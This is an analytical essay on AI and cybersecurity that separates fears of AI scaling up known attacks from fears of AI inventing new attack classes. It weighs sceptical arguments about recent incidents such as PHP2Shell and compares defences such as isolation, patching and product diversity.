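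The argument has become stronger since July, because Anthropic and OpenAI have announced weaknesses in cryptography that people use. If one of those weaknesses is practical, an attacker could forge the signatures on software updates and get into networks that way. Green had already argued that too few people had studied the problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remained. But the argument supports only a conditional warning that networks are in danger if an attack works at full strength, at a price somebody will pay, and against an algorithm the networks still rely on.

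There is also a weaker link between the two kinds of progress. The thoroughness with known tools that Green saw in the HAWK attack also helps with finding software flaws, so better cryptanalysis is some evidence that a model has become better at hacking in general. A direct test of hacking is much better evidence.

### Nobody can foresee future attacks, so patching is pointless

Few people state this argument outright. Its premise appears in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025), which ends by suggesting that the biggest surprises may come from paths "we can't imagine yet". Illumio's essay comes close to the argument's conclusion. It calls the existing security model broken and says it can't keep people safe in a world with AI, though it concedes that prevention sometimes works.

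Adkins and colleagues avoid this mistake. Most of their essay is about scale, although their warning of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers" sounds like a prediction of new kinds of attack. They say AI agents need to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful. None of these requires a new class of attack. Their hopes for defence also depend on finding and fixing flaws faster, until software makers can do so before release and customers can patch products without waiting for the maker.

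The essay overstates its claim that defenders can no longer assume they have time to patch after a flaw becomes known. That is true of some flaws, but defenders of most PHP servers had time because the exploit was hard to build.

The argument depends on the unstated assumption that unforeseen attacks make foreseen ones unimportant. Suppose a hospital faces 100 serious attempts a year, 99 using known methods and one using a new class of attack. If good maintenance stops 90% of the known attacks and none of the new ones, it cuts successful attacks from 100 to about 11. The hospital still can't stop the new attack, but giving up on maintenance wouldn't stop it either.

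Hardening can also help against attacks that nobody foresaw. Attackers often need several steps, and a new class of attack may provide only one of them, so hardening can still block the others. A defence built for one purpose also sometimes blocks a different attack, as KAISER did with Meltdown.

The argument is right that prevention can't put a limit on the worst case. A hospital that has fixed every known flaw still doesn't know how it would treat patients if all its computers failed. It needs a plan for treating them that doesn't depend on how the attacker got in.

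Two public appeals in 2026 kept the threat of new attacks in proportion. The Five Eyes agencies warned that previously unknown vulnerabilities would emerge and told leaders to assume that break-ins would happen. They still asked for faster patching, and described their recommended actions as "not new, but ... now urgent". In August, OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, said that existing levels of security would not be enough. The weaknesses it lists are all familiar, including old bugs, excessive permissions and weak logins. For systems that can't be patched without disrupting essential services, it recommends other safeguards that operators have checked.

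### AI only speeds up old methods, so the danger is ordinary

AI companies' own reports supply much of the evidence for this argument. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, say that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain novel offensive capability from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) finds that attackers typically combine AI with traditional tools. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about research released in August.

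These findings depend on what "novel" means. In its 2025 case studies, OpenAI asked whether its models had given attackers anything they couldn't have obtained from public sources. Both a new class of attack and an ordinary program that the attacker lacked the skill to write could meet that test. OpenAI could also see only what people did on its own platform, where its models refused openly malicious requests.

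A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported "novel AI-enabled malware" that changed its behaviour while running. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because Google described a new kind of tool and OpenAI described what its own models had added. Neither reported a new attack class. By May 2026, Google had found the AI-developed exploit for bypassing two-factor authentication, so a correct finding about AI's contribution can go out of date within months.

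Newport comes closest to drawing the sceptical conclusion. He accepts that language models have created significant security concerns, but argues that Mythos continued an existing trend. He describes its rise to 83.1% on a hacking benchmark, from 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, as solid incremental progress. However, the same scores mean the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. In Anthropic's Firefox test, working exploits rose from two to 181, although Newport is right that the test left out some of the browser's defences.

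Newport also cites an experiment in which all eight cheap, open models tested found a FreeBSD flaw whose discovery Anthropic had presented as an achievement for Mythos. One of his readers objected that the researchers had shown the models the faulty code, often with hints. Recognising a flaw in one function is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. But if Newport is right that cheap models can do the same work, Mythos would be less special and the worry about scale would be more serious, because anyone can run an open model.

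Familiar methods of attack can have unfamiliar consequences if there are enough attacks, and an argument that merges the two worries can miss this. Suppose a security team can clean up 10 break-ins a month. It can keep up with nine, but if it faces 12, its backlog grows by two every month and reaches 24 after a year, even if the team has dealt with every kind of attack involved before. *Cyber Superstorms* makes a similar distinction between routine incidents and those that overwhelm the people who respond. It cites Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used piece of Java software, which took thousands of security professionals to deal with and led one US federal department to put off mission-critical work for weeks.

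Old flaws can also become more dangerous without changing. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 that nobody fixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, Calif used AI to help build working exploits. If many of the bugs that software makers have set aside are similar, better models could make them dangerous at about the same time.

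Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, starts from the same premise as Newport but avoids the mistake. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a body funded by large AI companies, told the US Congress in June that the new models were on trend. An early 2025 forecast had predicted a score of 87% on a programming benchmark a year later. The leading models scored around 80%, and Mythos then reached 93%. Meserole still called the threat real, especially for water, energy and health organisations with few resources.

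The sceptical argument holds only for remedies. TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones* emphasises that the fundamentals of security still matter, and Meserole says that novel AI capabilities do not require novel security practices. Old methods of attack usually have known defences. Organisations may need to apply these defences much faster and more widely, but they don't have to wait for new ones.

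### No new class has appeared, so a superhuman attacker is fantasy

Stenberg is one of the clearest examples of a sceptic who mostly keeps the two worries separate. He reports that no AI had shown the curl project a vulnerability "of a novel kind", and he dismisses the excitement about Mythos as "primarily marketing". But he also insists that "the high quality chaos is real", because AI is producing so many good reports of ordinary flaws. He doesn't say that a superhuman attacker is impossible. Mozilla goes further towards that conclusion by predicting that models will not uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability.

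The absence of a new class is weaker evidence than it sounds, because new classes are rare even among the flaws that people find. Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers discover one new class for every 10,000 flaws. The table compares a model as inventive as those researchers with one 10 times as inventive, assuming that someone would recognise a new class.

| New classes per flaw found | Chance of none in 271 flaws | Chance of none in 23,000 flaws |
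|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (as inventive as people) | 97% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 (10 times as inventive) | 76% | Practically zero |

Firefox's 271 flaws therefore reveal very little about how inventive Mythos is. The more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing would be much better evidence if outsiders could study them, but most are still secret. Even if they were public, any conclusion would apply only to the kinds of flaw that the searches could detect.

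The argument also depends on an ambiguity in the word "superhuman". A model could be superhuman because it thinks of attacks that no person would, or because it does what a good researcher does thousands of times over. The absence of new classes of attack is evidence only against the first kind of superhuman ability. A model with the second kind could do enormous damage by exploiting ordinary memory errors.

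The phrase "superhuman cyber capabilities" can blur the two worries in alarmed arguments too. *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the PHP crisis to such capabilities in current models. This is reasonable if it means that AI helped people find and exploit flaws that others had missed for years. But PHP2Shell is not evidence that AI now invents new kinds of attack, since both flaws were known kinds of memory error.

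Sceptics are right that no public result shows models routinely inventing attack classes, even though people have pointed strong models at a lot of important code. Green likewise saw no truly groundbreaking intuition in the July cryptography results, but he did see measurable progress within five months and no sign of a ceiling. This evidence comes from the models people have tested, and it is much weaker evidence about far more capable models.

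### The feared disaster never came, so the warnings were hype

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The security researcher Troy Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, has a good answer to people who credited the emergency response with limiting the damage. He points out that a huge number of neglected websites never got the patch. If the flaw had been easy to exploit, attackers should have taken over many of them. They didn't, so patching can't be the whole explanation.

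Hunt's observation is strong evidence that the public exploits were poor, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, because at least one security firm had a much better exploit and kept it private. Hunt was also writing on 27 October, the day before Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on its firewalls, and a campaign against government equipment would not have shown up on neglected websites.

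How much the absence of a disaster should count against a warning depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of disaster at 1%, and an observer initially thinks the sceptic and the person giving the warning are equally likely to be right.

| What the warning predicted | What happened | Observer's new confidence in the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance of disaster | One quiet outcome | 55% |
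| A 20% chance of disaster each time | Ten independent quiet outcomes | 89% |
| A 95% chance of disaster | One quiet outcome | 95% |

One case in which no disaster happens is therefore strong evidence against a prediction that disaster was nearly certain, but only weak evidence against a claim that it was possible. Luitjes makes a similar distinction. He mocks security vendors who, in his telling, demanded that everyone patch within 15 minutes, but still calls the flaw critical and says people should patch as soon as possible.

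In *The Lion Isn’t Always In The Bushes*, the security firm Root Evidence makes a broader complaint about predictions that can't be proved wrong. If catastrophe doesn't arrive, forecasters can say that it needs more time or that their warnings worked, so the prediction becomes "a story that can survive every outcome". The firm asks them to say what should change, by how much and by when. That is fair, and sceptics who think the danger is hype should likewise say how many successful attacks would change their minds.

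Some alarmed forecasts have a date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that people at a small conference in October expected the internet to become severely hostile within six to 12 months. Some worried that it might become sensible to assume that attackers controlled any connected phone. Mowshowitz advised taking easy precautions and not panicking. The forecast runs until October 2027, so the quiet weeks after PHP2Shell don't refute it. However, "severely hostile" is too vague to test the forecast clearly.

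Root Evidence also argues that the number of published flaws has exploded while the number that attackers exploit has not. It says on its website that attackers never touched 98.5% of the flaws published since 2018. This is useful for deciding what to patch, but a small share of a fast-growing total can still be a growing problem. At the pace Google recorded for the first eight months of 2026, the year's total of exploited flaws would be about two-thirds higher than in 2025, a real increase but well short of an explosion.

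In *Cyber Apocalypse Overblown?*, McCann (2026) states the sceptical case more carefully, saying that AI-assisted discovery is "not yet" driving a surge in real attacks. PHP2Shell may be evidence about scale, but it couldn't test the worry about new classes of attack. Someone who stops trusting every AI warning because one flaw fell short of predictions is using a poor forecast about scale to answer a separate question about novelty.

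### What each defence is good for

Merging the two worries causes a practical problem because they call for partly different defences. The best defences against large numbers of ordinary flaws do little against a new class of flaw until somebody understands it.

| Defence | Against many known flaws | Against a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Closes flaws before attackers use them | Can't start until somebody has a fix |
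| Inventory of software and equipment | Shows which machines need a patch | Speeds up repair once the class is known |
| Secure coding | Prevents familiar mistakes | Helps mostly by luck |
| Isolation | Limits how far a break-in spreads | Does the same, unless the attack breaks the isolation itself |
| Diversity of components | Stops one flaw from affecting everyone, but adds products to patch | Makes it less likely that everything fails together |
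| Replaceable cryptography | Little help with ordinary software flaws | Shortens the move away from a broken algorithm |
| Recovery plans | Limit the length of a disruption | Do the same, but can't undo the theft of secrets |

Isolating machines from one another is probably the most worthwhile defence because it helps with both worries. *Mythos Zero Days Aren't the Real Problem* argues that the biggest weakness in many networks is a powerful machine that is on the public internet and can reach other powerful machines. Separating them limits the damage whether the attacker used a stolen password, an ordinary flaw or something new. Isolation has limits, though, since Spectre leaked data across boundaries meant to keep programs apart.

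Deciding whether to diversify products is harder. Suppose 100 hospitals all use one product, and each year there is a 1% chance that an unforeseen attack disables it everywhere. If half of them switch to a second, independent product with the same risk, the average number of disabled hospitals stays at one a year. The chance that all 100 are disabled in the same year falls from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance that at least 50 are disabled nearly doubles, to about 2%, and the hospitals together now have two products to patch.

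If the only worry is scale, it makes sense to put every hospital on the product with the best patching record. But a new class of attack could disable all of them at once, so someone worried about that might use more than one product and accept the extra routine work. The choice depends on whether the country could cope with losing half its hospitals' computers, and a general score for "AI cyber risk" would hide that question.

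Replaceable cryptography helps only against weaknesses that defenders, or someone willing to warn them, know about. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) argues that organisations need to be able to switch algorithms quickly, because AI may reveal new weaknesses faster than people expect. Entrust sells security products, but CIRG, an independent group of cryptographers, gave similar advice.

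The public appeals include much of what the table lists. The Five Eyes agencies ask organisations to patch faster and replace old systems, which addresses the worry about scale, but also to isolate systems that don't need a connection and to practise recovery. The August letter calls for limited permissions and several layers of defence. The agencies come close to recommending diversity when they warn against relying on a single technology. Neither document mentions replaceable cryptography.

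Mistakes in either direction are harmful. A company that believes nothing can be secured may leave the management page of its firewall open to the internet, as the victims of the PHP2Shell campaign did. A company that believes the danger is ordinary may patch everything on time but never consider what it would do if the one product it relies on failed everywhere. TrustedSec's *Mythos, memory loss, and the part infosec keeps missing* argues that people fixate on the most technically dramatic part of each new threat. That is a good reason to do the basic work first, but that work includes isolation and recovery.

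### Warning signs for each worry

Known attacks at scale should leave plenty of evidence. The most useful signs are about successful attacks and repairs, since discoveries alone can help defenders as much as attackers:

- **Attackers exploit a larger share of flaws.** Google's figure for early 2026 was about one in 431. At August's rate of disclosure, that would mean about 25 exploited flaws a month, while one in 100 would mean about 107.
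- **Repairs fall behind.** The backlog of serious flaws keeps growing, or attackers routinely exploit flaws before most owners can install the patch.
- **Exploits work on varied systems.** An attack like PHP2Shell succeeds across thousands of differently configured servers.
- **Autonomous attacks claim many victims.** Markovic describes an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. The same thing happening to thousands of organisations would be a much stronger sign.

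A new attack class would be harder to spot. One sign would be break-ins at fully patched, well-configured organisations with good records, where investigators can't find a known way in after weeks of work. A few unexplained break-ins would not mean much, because poor records are a common reason for them. It would be more worrying if products with no shared code began to fail in the same way, or if only a redesign could fix them. Spectre had both features, as it affected chips from competing companies and had no complete fix.

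Another sign would be a sudden, poorly explained effort to replace a technology. Some experts saw the NSA's December 2026 advice on cryptography this way, though others thought it only repeated existing policy. An AI result that specialists can reproduce but can't fit into any existing category would be more direct evidence. Defenders may see none of these signs before the first attack, so not seeing them is only mildly reassuring.

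A fall in the number of known flaws can be good news about scale, provided that people are still searching just as hard, but it is no evidence about unknown classes of attack. Before 2018, a tool that looks for memory errors would have given the same result whether or not Spectre was possible, so its result couldn't have helped anyone decide whether it was. People who merge the two worries may still treat the fall as good news about both.

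Reducing known flaws can still affect the risk from new ones. Simplifying code might remove an unknown weakness by accident. But if scans of Firefox one day find nothing, attackers who still want to get in will have to look elsewhere.
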